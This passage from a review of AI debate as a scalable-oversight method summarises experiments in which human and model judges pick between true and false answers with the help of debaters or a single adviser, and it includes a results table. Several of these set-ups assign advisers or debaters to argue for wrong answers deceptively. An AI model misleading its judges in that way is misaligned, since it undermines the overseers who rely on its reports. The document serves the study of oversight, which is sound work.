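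The later results for GPT-4o in *FindTheFlaws* and for the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained also suggest that recognising a wrong answer and explaining what is wrong with it are separate skills, though neither result measures the same gap. Prover–estimator debate suits a critic that can recognise a wrong answer but can't explain it, because an estimator can give a claim a low probability without giving a reason. But the judge then has only the probability, with no explanation to check.

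### Debates with human judges

The first large experiments with human judges were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 people questions about stories of around 5,000 words. For each question they had 90 seconds to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. Seeing short quotations that writers had chosen to support each answer improved their accuracy, but adding the writers' arguments didn't improve it further.

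In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether a back-and-forth exchange would work better. They added counter-arguments and gave the judges up to five minutes. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference could be due to chance. But these judges could read the story themselves, and the arguments left them less time to do so.

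Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judges. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could quote short passages, and the software marked each genuine quotation. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 74% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges did no better with a debate than with a single adviser.

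A few months later, AI debaters did much better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which also hid the stories and verified the quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with only the question and the two answers. In tests with model judges, selecting more persuasive arguments made the judges more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser.

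An opponent helps by supplying evidence that a dishonest adviser would leave out. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the wrong decisions judges made after talking to a single human adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the honest debater still has to present that evidence, and the judge has to notice it. The published percentages imply that judges got 24 of the human debates wrong, and that in nine of these the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater, while in eleven the honest debater failed to use important evidence.

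All the judges in these experiments could read a story, but they lacked either the text or the time to read it. A verified quotation gave them the part they needed. Michael and colleagues say it isn't clear how the result would carry over to larger gaps in knowledge, or to gaps in skill.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, came closer to testing a gap in knowledge. They asked 507 non-experts about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, got help, and then chose again. One group had a single adviser. The other four groups read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which made three arguments of up to 100 words. One of those four groups made its second choice about a different statement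 on the same topic. The study used no hidden text or verified quotations. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

| What the judge lacked | Before or without help | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read the story | 75% | not tested | 72% |
| The story (human debaters) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| The story (AI debaters) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
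| Knowledge of the topic | 41% (debate group), 51% (adviser group) | 49% | 58% |

The rise from 41% to 58% in the last row is statistically significant. But guessing would have given 50%, so part of the rise came from people giving up answers that were worse than guesses. The percentages imply that this group had only about 92 people, so its lead over guessing could be luck, and so could its lead over the adviser group's 49%.

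Two more groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to about 59%. This is better evidence that debate helped, though 59% is still far below 88%. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate reached 74%. Results were mixed for the weaker models that Carro and colleagues used as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%.

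The kind of gap doesn't explain all of the lower scores. Khan and colleagues trained their judges and kept only the better ones, while Carro and colleagues deliberately included many people with false beliefs. Debate can still work when judges hold strong beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people with prior beliefs about COVID-19 judged claims about it with 70.1% accuracy after debates. But the missing quotations probably matter a lot. A judge who reads that an aircraft flew commercially, and then that it didn't, can only decide which account sounds more likely, unless there is evidence to check, such as a page from an airline's timetable.

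Those judges lacked facts, which a debater with a reliable source could have supplied. A judge who lacks a skill is worse off. Among these experiments, Barnes and Christiano's physics debates come closest to that situation and produced the obfuscated arguments. McAleese and colleagues also noticed that their code reviewers had plenty of experience with Python but sometimes lacked the domain knowledge a task needed.

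Suppose two debaters disagree about whether the edge of a shadow on a mammogram is irregular. They can split the claim into one about the left side of the edge and one about the right, but an untrained judge can't assess those either. The judge could learn from a textbook quotation that irregular edges are a warning sign, but not whether this edge is irregular. The debaters would do better to agree on a biopsy.
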